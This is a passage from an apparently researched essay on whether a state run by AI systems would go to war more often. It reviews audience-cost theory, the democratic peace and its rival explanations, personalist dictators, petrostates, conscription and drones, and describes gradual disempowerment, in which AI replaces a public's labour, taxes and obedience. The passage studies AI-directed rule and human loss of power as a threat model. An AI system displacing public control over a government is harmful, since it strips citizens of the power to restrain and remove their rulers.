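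This explains why a threatening leader's papers might not mention audience costs, but it is less convincing for the leader being threatened. If Khrushchev believed Kennedy was trapped, he had no obvious reason to hide that from his colleagues, and saying so would have helped him justify removing the missiles.

The selection problem affects archives too, but Schultz had recommended studying crises historically to see whether fear of punishment influenced what leaders did. That fear can leave traces even when nobody has to back down, as the recordings of Kennedy's meetings show.

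Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), Slantchev describes the theory's first premise as saying that a leader who backs down loses something beyond whatever was at stake. Snyder and Borghard look for a penalty imposed simply because a leader failed to carry out a threat. Suppose the September warning had made hawkish voters expect more of Kennedy, so that they would have punished inaction more severely. The extra punishment would be an audience cost by Slantchev's wording, but Snyder and Borghard would find it hard to separate from the voters' existing views on Cuba.

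*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), by Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min, applied statistical text analysis to more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. Soviet actions affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than statements did, and private statements affected it more than public ones. This fits poorly with the theory that publicity makes threats believable, but the evidence comes from one crisis, and the Soviet leader answered to party colleagues rather than voters.

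### Where the evidence conflicts

Experiments and archives differ on how people who oppose war react when a leader backs down. In the survey experiments, doves disapproved of a leader who broke a threat, but after Suez much of the British public seemed relieved. Snyder and Borghard suspect that surveys make a broken threat more noticeable than ordinary news coverage does. Doves also object to the threat itself, so a real leader whose public opposes war may lose little more support by backing down.

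The evidence on what rivals notice conflicts in a similar way. In a study by Takei and colleagues, Americans expected a foreign leader who had bluffed to lose approval at home. Khrushchev and Nasser do not seem to have reasoned this way. The Americans were asked directly about public approval, whereas a government in a crisis has to think of that question for itself.

Weeks found statistically that states were less likely to resist regimes whose leaders could visibly be removed, yet Snyder and Borghard found little sign in the archives that rivals thought about leaders being punished at home. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both could be right if accountability makes threats effective in some other way. Snyder and Borghard suggest, for example, that democracies may be better at choosing whom to threaten. Colleagues who can remove an autocrat may likewise discourage him from making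 reckless threats.

If rivals respond to a leader's fear of punishment, an AI-directed state would lose credibility when its public lost the power to punish its leader. If they respond to a record of well-chosen threats, the state could keep much of its credibility as long as its AI systems chose carefully. Both conclusions are deductions, and existing evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

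## The democratic peace and its rival explanations

Threatening to punish leaders who bluff is only one way a public might keep its country out of war. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people will be slow to agree to a war if they have to bear its burdens. They would have to fight in it, fund it out of their own property, repair the damage and take on a debt they could never clear, because another war would always be coming. But a ruler who owns the state loses nothing, Kant argued. He keeps his hunting and his palaces, and can go to war for petty reasons, "as if it were a sort of pleasant outing".

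Kant called a state that needs its citizens' consent a republic, which he distinguished from a democracy. In a republic, the executive is separate from the legislature, and the system represents the people. He thought direct rule by everyone was always despotic, whereas a monarch could at least govern in a republican spirit. His example was Frederick II of Prussia, who called himself the highest servant of the state. But Frederick had invaded Silesia within months of taking the throne, so governing in a republican spirit did little by itself to keep the peace.

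Kant also wanted to abolish standing armies over time and to stop states from borrowing to fund their foreign affairs. He argued that standing armies set off arms races and cost so much that rulers start wars to relieve the burden. Credit makes it easy for a government to go to war before its citizens have paid for it. The consent argument seems to depend on these reforms, because citizens have much less reason to hesitate over a war that hired soldiers will fight and later generations will pay for.

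The argument also implies that republics should be more peaceful towards everyone, since citizens should dread the burdens of war whoever the enemy is. Modern research does not clearly show that they are.

### Peace between democracies, but not with everyone

*Applications*, a 2023 set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, summarizes the modern finding that democracies are no more or less prone to conflict in general, but almost never fight each other. Some researchers dispute the first claim. Kenneth Benoit, for example, argued in 1996 that democracies are more peaceful overall. The second claim has much wider support. Bruce Russett, who led much of the statistical work, estimated that in the decades after 1946 pairs of democracies were about one-eighth as likely as other pairs to threaten each other with force, and about one-tenth as likely to use it.

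Researchers usually compare pairs of states year by year. Many measure democracy with the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10 and reflects how a country chooses its leaders, what limits them and who can take part in politics. They often count a state as a democracy if it scores at least 6 or 7. They normally define a war as fighting between states that kills at least 1,000 people in battle. The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset covers lesser clashes.

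Some awkward cases depend on these definitions. Britain declared war on democratic Finland in December 1941, but the two countries barely fought, so the conflict falls below the threshold. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999 under elected governments, and whether that counts as an exception depends on how democratic Pakistan was.

Wars are also so rare that a long peace can be luck. If any two states had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, there would be a 37% chance that none of ten pairs of democracies went to war in a century, even if democracy made no difference. With a hundred pairs, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. The nineteenth century, when there were few democracies, is therefore weak evidence for the democratic peace by itself. Many studies count lesser disputes because they are more common than wars.

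Nobody can assign democracy to countries at random, so some third factor might cause both democracy and peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the link between democracy and peace. By their measure, that link is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. The comparison covers only hidden factors. Political scientists have weaker evidence about how democracy causes peace than biologists have about how smoke causes cancer.

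Other doubts concern the statistical methods. In 2001 Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon argued that researchers should compare each pair of states with its own past, because pairs differ in so many ways. When they did this themselves, the effect of democracy disappeared. Defenders of the democratic peace replied that this method drops every pair that never had a dispute, and those pairs are much of the evidence for peace.

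Dafoe, Oneal and Russett found in *The Democratic Peace* that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the proportion of democracies in the world grew after 1816. They reached this result by correcting the tests and data behind another suggestion from critics, that the peace weakens as democracies become more common.

### Shared norms

One explanation is that democratic politicians learn a norm of settling conflicts by negotiation at home, and try to follow it abroad. They respect other democracies as just states and trust them to negotiate too, but they don't respect or trust autocracies. The norm can therefore account for a peace that holds only between democracies. If this explanation is right, the peace also depends on recognition, so a democracy that is new, or that foreign leaders don't regard as democratic, should get little protection.

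*The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (Rosato 2003) doubts that democracies apply their domestic norms abroad at all. Liberal principles allow wars of self-defence and perhaps wars to stop grave abuses, but the world's few liberal democracies took part in 66 of the 108 imperial and colonial wars on a standard list for 1815 to 1975. Half of those 66 wars were against previously independent peoples. Britain began trying to conquer Afghanistan in 1838 to create a buffer against Russia, and France invaded Tunisia in 1881 for fear that Italy would take it. Neither Russia nor Italy had acted in either place, so Rosato does not accept that these wars were defensive.

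Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, replies that Rosato misses the logic of the theory, which is about how two democracies treat each other. Colonial wars are weak evidence about that, but they do count against a broader claim Rosato also tested, that democratic leaders bring habits of compromise to all their foreign dealings.

Covert action is more damaging to the shared-norms explanation. The United States helped overthrow the elected governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. A defender of norms can answer that Washington did not see either as a real democracy, but shared norms explain very little if governments decide who counts as a democracy after a dispute has begun. The secrecy is easier to understand if leaders expected their own public to object to an open attack.

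### Slow and open government

Another group of explanations relies on institutions. An elected leader has to win over voters, a legislature and interest groups before going to war. This takes time, and it happens in public, which makes a surprise attack difficult. Two democracies in a crisis therefore have time to negotiate, and neither has to strike first for fear that the other will.

The institutional explanation accounts for wars between democracies and autocracies differently from the normative one. An autocrat who sees that a democracy is slow to fight may demand concessions, which the democracy may eventually refuse. Or the democracy may strike first because it can't rule out a surprise attack.

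If institutions slow a democracy's move to war, they should do so against any opponent, but they often haven't. President Harry Truman committed American forces to Korea within days of the North's invasion in June 1950 without asking Congress to declare war. Israel, a democracy, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a surprise attack in June 1967. Two democracies might still move more slowly against each other, perhaps because their publics see less need for haste, but then the peace depends partly on what those publics think of each other.

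Signalling offers another explanation. If audience costs and open opposition make a democracy's threats more believable, two democracies in a crisis should each quickly learn how resolved the other is and reach a settlement. When a democracy faces an autocracy, the autocracy's intentions remain hard to read.

Rosato objects that open politics can produce more information than a rival can interpret. In 1967, Israeli domestic politics produced so much noise that Egypt's president, Nasser, could find support in it for whatever he already believed. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, reply that this case fits the theory. If good signals prevent wars, the crises that end in war should mostly be those where signals failed.

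They add that the theory only claims a tendency. If democracies signaled credibly in only 10% of 500 crises, democracy would still have made the difference in 50, and a critic who looked only at the other 450 would miss it. They are right about single cases, but their argument also means that no single war can count against the theory. Only comparisons of how often crises end in war can do that, and Downes and Sechser found serious faults in the data behind such comparisons. Takei and colleagues' 2026 experiment also found no clear advantage for democracies.

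Potter and Baum point out that democracy and press freedom coincide almost perfectly, so it is hard to tell from a statistical link between democracy and peace whether elections or a free press is the cause.

### Why a large coalition makes a leader choosy about wars

In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) start from what leaders need to stay in office, an approach that became known as selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It may be millions of voters in a democracy and a few thousand officers and officials in a dictatorship.

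Leaders can reward their coalition of supporters with private goods, such as cash and jobs, which only its members receive. They can also provide public goods, such as national security, which benefit everyone. Private goods are a cheap way to keep a small coalition happy, but in a large coalition each member's share is too small.

Suppose two leaders are each fighting a war with an even chance of victory, and victory would be worth $1,000 to every resident. Each has a spare $1 billion. Spending it on the war would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth $300 to each supporter. A dictator with a coalition of 10,000 supporters could instead give each of them $100,000, so he hands the money out. A democratic leader with a coalition of 50 million could give each supporter only $20, so she spends the money on the war. With these numbers, leaders choose the war effort over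 handouts if their coalition is larger than about 3.3 million.

The two leaders also face different prospects after a defeat. The dictator's supporters still have their $100,000, and losing the war has cost them only $1,000. They will also hesitate to desert him, because if a new ruler would pick 10,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million, a deserter has about a 1% chance of a place. The democrat has spent everything on a war she lost and has nothing left to offer voters, who risk little by choosing someone else. She therefore has good reason to start only wars she expects to win.

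Democratic leaders' reluctance to fight without good odds can explain peace between democracies without any goodwill between them. Suppose a democratic leader will fight only with at least a 70% chance of winning, while a dictator will fight with 30%. If two democracies agree on the odds, at least one will want to settle, because they can't both have a 70% chance. If a democracy with a 70% chance faces a dictator with 30%, both may be willing to fight. A democracy is also an unattractive target because it will put so much into the war. In this theory, a weak democracy at odds with a strong one usually gives way, and that counts as peace in the data.

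Selectorate theory can therefore explain colonial wars, which democracies mostly expected to win. It also fits records of up to about 140 states from 1816 to 1993. Leaders with large coalitions avoided wars unless they were overwhelmingly likely to win, and were somewhat less careful about disputes short of war. Leaders with small coalitions showed no such caution about either.

The evidence on what happens to defeated leaders is thinner. Rosato found in one dataset that democratic leaders who lost wars tended to lose office, but there were only four such leaders, so he drew no firm conclusion. Slantchev and colleagues answer that the small number supports the theory, because leaders who expect punishment for defeat will avoid wars they might lose. Their argument is reasonable, but democracies would also have had few defeats if they were simply richer and stronger than their opponents.

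In one laboratory experiment, punishment for losing did not make democratically chosen leaders cautious about starting a fight. Their groups punished them for losing more often than autocratic leaders were punished, yet they were more likely than autocratic leaders to fight rather than accept a settlement. They also did not put more resources into the conflict overall. These results come from a laboratory game, which is very different from a war.

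Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) model how the risk of losing office affects leaders' decisions in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*. In their model, democratic leaders generally avoid disputes, but a leader in serious danger of removal may "gamble for resurrection" by starting one. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of staying in office without a war, a 60% chance after a victory and none after a defeat. A war with only a 30% chance of success raises her overall chance to 18%. The same war would lower the chances of a leader who already has an 80% chance of staying in office, so the public's power to remove leaders restrains secure leaders most.

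### Trade, borders and American power

Critics have proposed several causes of peace that have little to do with voters. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that rich countries have less use for conquest, because much of their wealth comes from skills and investment that an army can't easily seize. He also argued that countries with similar aims have less to fight about, and that open financial markets let a government show resolve. Investors take their money out when a government makes a dangerous threat, and a less determined government would not accept that loss. Once Gartzke controlled for these factors, democracy no longer had a detectable effect on disputes.

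Allan Dafoe re-ran Gartzke's analysis in 2011 and found that the result depended on questionable statistical choices. How to interpret the result also depends on why democracies have open markets. If they open their markets because voters want them to, trade and investment are part of how democracy brings peace, and a model that holds them fixed would understate democracy's importance. If instead markets produce democracy, Gartzke is right to treat them as a rival cause.

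Douglas Gibler's *Bordering on Peace* (2007) attributes the democratic peace mainly to settled borders. A country whose neighbours threaten its territory tends to build a large army and concentrate power in the central government, which makes democracy hard to establish. A country with secure borders can more easily become democratic, and it has already resolved the kind of dispute that most often leads to war. Gibler found that joint democracy had no separate effect on peace once he controlled for how settled borders were. Johann Park and Michael Colaresi re-examined his data in 2014 and found that the effect remained.

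Another explanation for the peace among democracies is that most of them were on the same side. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa thought that the Cold War explained much of the pattern, and Rosato attributes it to American dominance, mainly through NATO. Slantchev and colleagues cite an analysis in which adding joint NATO membership did not alter the effect of democracy. They also note that Austria and Switzerland have been at peace outside NATO, while Greece and Turkey have clashed inside it. This is a good answer to the claim about NATO, but American influence extends to countries outside the alliance, such as Japan and Australia, which also have American protection.

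Imai and Lo conclude from their calculation that the alternative causes researchers have identified so far are far too weak to explain the whole pattern. Several of them together could still explain a good part of it, and each may matter more in some periods than in others.

### Are voters less willing to attack a democracy?

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested part of the theory directly in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine a country that was about to build a nuclear weapon, and varied at random whether it was a democracy. They also specified whether it was an ally and a major trading partner, so that respondents wouldn't guess. When the country was a democracy, support for a military strike was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues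 found a similar reluctance in their seven-country replication.

Tomz and Weeks also asked what respondents expected to happen. Respondents saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less of a threat and thought it more immoral to attack one. They did not generally expect a strike on a democracy to bring greater losses or be more likely to fail. The public's reluctance therefore seems to fit the norms explanation better than Kant's, in which citizens weigh the losses they would suffer in a war. This finding does not count against selectorate theory in the same way, because that theory is about what leaders expect from a war.

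Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed in 2018 that telling people that a country is democratic also changes their beliefs about its region, wealth and other traits. Some of the reluctance to attack democracies may therefore be reluctance to attack countries that seem familiar. A gap of 11 to 13 points could decide a close vote in a legislature, but it would not stop a government that didn't need anyone's approval.

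### Which explanations need a public that can punish

The table sorts the explanations by whether they could still work if citizens lost their power over the government. The last column is a deduction from each theory.

| Explanation | What keeps the peace | Does it need a public with power? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's consent argument | Citizens refuse to pay for a war | Yes |
| Slow and open government | Leaders have to win support in public first | Yes |
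| Signalling | Leaders fear punishment for empty threats, or the opposition exposes them | Yes, or another domestic audience |
| Selectorate theory | A large coalition removes leaders who lose wars | Yes, or another large coalition |
| Public reluctance to attack democracies | Voters object and leaders have to listen | Yes |
| Norms among leaders | Leaders trust and respect each other | No |
| Capitalist peace | Conquest pays badly and investors react to threats | No |
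| Territorial peace | Neighbours have settled their borders | No |
| American power | A dominant ally discourages fighting | No |

The norms explanation is the hardest to apply to an AI-run state. Democratic politicians learn their norms in a system that removes people who refuse to compromise, and it is unclear how long the habit of compromise would last without that system. Foreign leaders would also have to keep believing in the habit. If the norms explanation is right, a state that shut out its citizens would soon stop looking like a democracy to other states and would lose their trust, even if its conduct hadn't changed.

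An AI-directed state would lose the restraints that depend on a public, but it could still have open markets, settled borders and a powerful ally. Data on democracies are a poor guide to how peaceful it would be, because so many democracies have had these advantages as well as elections, which makes the effects hard to separate.

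## States whose publics already have little hold over war

The closest evidence on how an AI-directed state might behave comes from states whose publics have lost part of their influence over war. Citizens of a personalist dictatorship fight and suffer in the ruler's wars but cannot remove him. A government with enough oil does not need to tax its citizens. In several modern democracies, voters can remove a leader, but most of them may bear little of the burden of a war. The public in an AI-directed state might be both powerless and spared most of the burden of fighting, and no existing state fully combines the two.

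### Dictators whom nobody can remove

Weeks moved from studying threats to studying wars in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She sorts autocracies by whether anyone in the elite can punish the leader and by whether civilians or officers are in charge. In what she calls a machine, such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, a civilian leader answers to other civilians, while the leader of a junta answers to fellow officers. She calls personalist rulers bosses if they are civilians, like Stalin, and strongmen if they come from the military, like Muammar Qaddafi of Libya.

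She expects personalist rulers to start more conflicts, partly because they are unlikely to lose power over a failed war. The people who gain absolute power also tend to be those who were most willing to use violence to get it, and their advisers are often afraid to disagree with them. *Why Putin is Losing* (Koning, 2022) applied this argument to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two weeks into the war, Russia's only significant gain was the city of Kherson.

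The results mostly fit her theory. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues 2016), a set of reviews of the book, reports that bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies to start militarized disputes after 1945. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start them, and juntas fell in between. The table shows how often each type lost the wars it fought between 1921 and 2007. The junta figure is from the roundtable, and the others are from Michael McKoy's 2015 review, reposted by Almeida.

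| Regime | Who can remove the leader | Share of wars lost |
|---|---|---|
| Strongmen | Nobody, reliably | 73% |
| Bosses | Nobody, reliably | 56% |
| Juntas | Fellow officers | 38% (3 of 8) |
| Democracies | Voters | 28% |
| Machines | Civilian elites | 25% |

Personalist rulers were also far more likely than other leaders to stay in office after a defeat. Saddam Hussein kept power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War.

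Wars are so rare that a few decisions about how to count them can change these percentages. Imperial Japan fought four of the juntas' eight wars, and Weeks scored three of those four as draws. Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers, points out that Weeks could reasonably have treated Japan's wars as a single war that Japan lost. The juntas would then have lost three wars out of five, which is slightly worse than the bosses' record.

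Her four types also leave out most autocracies. Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen account for only 41% of the almost 5,000 country-years of autocratic rule in Weisiger's figures for 1945 to 2000. The rest belong to new or unstable regimes and others that did not fit, including most of the Persian Gulf monarchies. Some of these might count as machines, since a monarch's relatives can depose him, as the crown prince of Qatar did to his father in 1995.

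Personalist rulers may lose wars because of how they guard against coups, as well as because of poor judgement. Measures such as replacing good officers with loyal ones and allowing little realistic training could make them lose a war that was sensible to start.

The Soviet record also fits the theory poorly. McKoy counts four Soviet invasions, of Finland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and only the first took place under Stalin. Collective leaderships, which Weeks expects to be careful, ordered the other three.

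Some parts of her explanation apply better than others to a state run by AI. An AI system would not have reached power by intimidating rivals, so its readiness to use force would depend on how its developers had trained it, and it could be more or less cautious than Stalin. Officials might still hide failures from it if reporting them was dangerous. The clearest similarity between an AI-run state and a personalist dictatorship would be the ruler's freedom from punishment, so the analogy is strongest if that freedom is what makes personalist rulers warlike.

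### Impunity or fear?

Saddam is one of Weeks's main examples of a ruler who could gamble because nobody could hold him to account. McKoy suggests that he invaded Kuwait in 1990 because he was afraid. Kuwait was pumping so much oil that the price fell, and Saddam needed oil revenue to buy the loyalty of important groups at home. The invasion also kept a large and increasingly discontented army busy outside Iraq. He may have refused to withdraw because he expected a revolt, and parts of Iraq did rise up after his defeat.

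Military strongmen start more international wars than either civilian dictators or more constrained military regimes, possibly because they have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination if they lose power (Geddes 2014). Like an elected leader in serious danger of removal, such a ruler may gamble for resurrection.

Hein Goemans, another of the roundtable's reviewers, makes the same case about Argentina's junta. Weeks had dismissed fear of punishment as a motive for the Falklands invasion because few of Galtieri's predecessors had suffered after leaving office, but Galtieri himself went to prison. Goemans counted 121 South American leaders who lost power between 1945 and 1982. About 38% left by irregular means, and 76% of those faced exile, prison or death. Among the 60% who left in the normal way, only about one in ten faced any of these punishments.

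If dictators start wars because nobody can punish them, a state directed by AI might start at least as many. But if they start wars because they fear being overthrown, a government without that fear would lack one of their main motives. Both are deductions, and the second assumes that neither the AI systems nor the people who benefit from their rule have anything to fear from losing control.

### Audiences that want a war

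Some audiences that can punish a leader have pushed him towards war, although Weeks's theory treats such audiences mostly as a restraint. Goemans argues that Galtieri mainly feared Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander, who had backed him for the presidency on condition that he act over the Falklands.

Alexander Downes cites Japan, whose constitution let the army or navy bring down a civilian cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, and the cabinet could not stop them. In 1967 Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting President Nasser. Weeks had classed Nasser as a strongman who made such decisions himself.

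Weeks replied that she classifies a regime by who can remove the leader, so she counts a regime as a junta if its civilian prime minister answers to generals. She also agreed that machines are restrained only if civilians control the military. That makes the theory more consistent, but applying it to a new regime requires finding out who really controls the army, which outsiders may not know.

By analogy, letting a few people overrule its systems might not make an AI-directed state more peaceful. A committee of generals, for example, might reject a system's recommendation to compromise.

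### Governments that live on oil

A ruler who needs taxes has to keep taxpayers productive and reasonably cooperative. Oil revenue makes a ruler less dependent on them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan said in an interview for the Wilson Center's *Petro Politics* that leaders of oil-rich countries often face less accountability and become more authoritarian.

Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, studied whether such states also fight more. He defined a petrostate as a state that gets at least a tenth of its national income from oil. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of his results, petrostates were 56% more likely than other states to become involved in conflicts and 94% more likely to start them. The summary calls these conflicts wars, but Colgan counted militarized disputes. The larger figure for starting disputes suggests that petrostates were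 not simply victims of neighbours who wanted their oil.

Colgan found that the type of government made a large difference. Revolutionary governments with oil started disputes at more than three times the rate of comparable states without it. He argues that people who come to power through revolution are unusually willing to take risks, and that oil then gives them money for weapons and protection from opponents at home. Oil can also encourage caution, because an exporter needs customers and safe shipping.

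Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have as much oil money and as little democracy as the aggressive petrostates. Hagerdal (2021) notes that they have started few disputes, kept more limited armed forces and remained close allies of the United States. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates did lead a military intervention in Yemen from 2015, but the three states' overall record makes it hard to argue that a government becomes aggressive just because it stops needing its citizens' money.

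American protection may account for part of the difference. It gives the Gulf monarchies safety that they might otherwise seek by force, and they would risk losing that protection if they attacked their neighbours. Revolutionary governments often come to power by overthrowing an American ally, so they start without American protection and lack that reason not to attack.

If AI systems and machines produced most of a state's wealth, its government, like a petrostate's, would need few taxpayers. The analogy suggests that its conduct would then depend heavily on the aims of whoever, or whatever, was in charge. A petrostate has a reason for caution, because oil is worth little to a government that cannot sell it abroad. An automated state might lack that reason, since its economy might supply much of what the government needs at home.

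### Voters who neither serve nor pay

Kant thought that citizens would hesitate over a war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. The United States ended conscription in 1973. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found through survey experiments that a draft makes Americans less willing to support a war, apparently out of self-interest.

The Vietnam draft lottery was a real-life version of the experiment. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates to decide which young men to call up first. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) found that, among men who had been preparing for college, those whose dates were drawn early became more opposed to the war. Because chance alone had decided who was at greater risk of being drafted, that risk almost certainly caused the difference.

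Politicians respond to personal risk as well. *No Kin in the Game* (2023), by Eoin McGuirk, Nathaniel Hilger and Nicholas Miller, compares American legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had draft-age daughters during the four twentieth-century wars fought with conscripts. Having a draft-age son reduced support for conscription bills by 10% to 17%. An AI system has no children who could be drafted, though its developers could train it to give weight to soldiers' lives.

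Comparisons between countries give less support to the idea that conscription prevents war. Jeffrey Pickering's *Dangerous Drafts?* (2011) found that states with conscript armies used force abroad more often between 1946 and 2001. States in dangerous regions are more likely to have a draft, which could explain some of the difference. But a draft also gives a government a large supply of cheap soldiers, so it can make war easier to wage even if it makes voters more reluctant to fight.

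Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument about money in *Taxing Wars* (2018). The United States raised taxes to pay for much of the Korean War, but cut them while fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq and borrowed instead. Kreps argues that voters who are not taxed for a war follow it less closely and put less pressure on leaders to end it. In *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), she and Gustavo Flores-Macías reported experiments in the United States and Britain in which support for a war was lower if it would be funded by taxes rather than borrowing.

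The experiments are better evidence than the history, because those wars differed in more than how the government paid for them. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Korea cost about 4% of national output in its most expensive year, compared with a little over 1% for the wars after 2001. A government can borrow more easily for a small war than a large one, and voters might have followed the later wars less closely however the government had funded them.

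In *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk*, Potter sees these changes as part of a wider loosening of democratic control. The American military recruits volunteers from a fairly narrow part of society and supplements them with contractors. It increasingly fights armed groups that voters know little about, and the fighting is often short and complicated, so the president has a larger information advantage over voters. Uncrewed aircraft put fewer Americans at risk and attract less notice. Presidents also make most international agreements without asking the Senate to ratify a treaty, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal.

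These changes did not require a dictator. Potter argues that even well-meaning leaders have reasons to escape constraints, which hinder them immediately but bring benefits only slowly. He expects leaders who escape them to decide less carefully when to threaten and fight. His essay identifies plausible causes but doesn't measure their effects, and several of the trends are specific to the United States.

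These democracies still differ from an AI-directed state because their voters can bring back the draft, demand war taxes or remove a president when a war goes badly. In 2006, with no draft in force, American voters took control of Congress from President George W. Bush's party, and the unpopular war in Iraq was a major reason.

### Drones and escalation

Voters might approve of using force more often if drones spare soldiers' lives. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this with survey experiments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). Americans were more willing to support an operation with drones than one with ground troops. The difference was much smaller between drones and piloted aircraft, which already expose few people to danger. Support also depended on the mission's purpose. Drones therefore seem to increase public support for force somewhat, but voters still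 don't approve of every war a leader proposes.

Whether drones lead to more war also depends on what happens after someone shoots one down. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), military officers and other national security professionals played out crises in which a rival destroyed one of their aircraft. Groups that lost a drone escalated less than groups that lost a crewed aircraft.

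The same pattern appeared in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying it would have made a big difference if a person had been on board. Six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed the militia it blamed. Other things had changed by then, so the comparison is only suggestive.

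This restraint after a loss might not fully offset the greater willingness to use drones. Suppose a government sends 100 crewed flights a year near a rival's border. The rival shoots down 2% of them, and each loss has a 30% chance of leading to retaliation, which gives 0.6 acts of retaliation a year. With drones, the government might send 400 flights, and the rival might shoot down 4% because it has less fear of the response. Even if the chance of retaliation falls to 10%, the 16 losses would lead to 1.6 acts of retaliation a year. The chance would have to fall to just under 4% to keep the total at 0.6. Lin-Greenberg's result covers only what happens after a loss, so it doesn't show whether drones increase or reduce retaliation overall.

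In *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke doubts that making force easier to use simply leads to more war. Both sides can see which has better machines, so the weaker state may give way where it would once have fought. He expects automation to change where states fight and what they fight over more than how often they fight. A state with robots might intervene in places it would not have thought worth its soldiers' lives. Gartzke considers the net effect uncertain, and adds that the uncertainty could itself make war more likely.

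Gartzke also doubts that robots can make war painless. A side that loses its machines can refuse to accept defeat, and an enemy that can't kill soldiers has a reason to attack civilians instead. Such attacks put pressure on a government that has to care what its civilians want. An AI-directed state might have little reason to give in to them. If so, its enemies would do better to attack its data centres and power supply. This is a deduction from his argument, and it assumes that the state would place little value on its people's lives once it no longer needed their support.

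## How AI could end a state's dependence on its public

Oil revenue and volunteer armies let a government do without some of what its citizens provide, and AI might let it do without almost all of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their work, even if no AI system seizes power.

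People influence a state openly by voting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have influence because the state needs their labour, taxes and obedience, and so has to keep them reasonably willing to supply these. If AI supplied all three, elections might continue, but the government would have much less reason to look after its citizens. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to shape policy and public opinion, and so grow richer still.

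### Why rulers shared power

Whether a government would neglect people it no longer needed depends partly on why governments gave them power. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel 2026), a literature review, finds several practical motives. Rulers needed large armies, which were easier to raise if the men who fought got political rights. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrialists came to need educated workers. Where the gap between rich and poor narrowed, the rich had less reason to fear that poor voters would redistribute their wealth.

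The review gives less weight to fear of an armed public. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Qaddafi in 2011. Large-scale automation could weaken the other motives. Von Knebel considers automated labour and rising inequality a greater threat to democracy than automated armies or cheaper repression.

This history is suggestive, but the review deliberately leaves out democracies that began in revolution, so it may overstate the role of elites' choices. People can also keep a right after the reason for granting it has gone. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting eighteen-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote. But the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers, so this case doesn't show what would happen if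 it didn't need them at all.

### What AI would have to supply

According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of American federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and corporate income tax brought in about 11%. If half the people who paid that 84% stopped working, the government would lose about 42% of its revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and workers paid only 10%, the same strike would reduce revenue by 5%.

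For a state to stop depending on its public, AI would have to do most of the paid work, and the government would have to be able to tax the AI's owners. Research cited by von Knebel suggests that taxing them is difficult when they can move their capital abroad. Data centres, like oilfields, are hard to move, but software and profits are not. The government would also have to care less about people because it no longer needed their money. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether the link between taxation and representation is that important. Many pensioners, for example, pay no tax on wages, but politicians court them because they vote.

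A government also needs soldiers and police who will obey it. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a crackdown requires 20 units and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 36%. Machines running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse, which would suit a ruler who controlled the software. But if developers had trained the software to reject illegal orders, the ruler might lose the whole force at once.

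Machines would have to hold territory and police streets as well as destroy targets. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi using only aerial drones and armed ground vehicles, according to Severini's *War by Other Means* (2026). No Ukrainian was on the battlefield, but soldiers piloted the machines remotely and could have refused to. Severini adds that both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, which have killed combatants.

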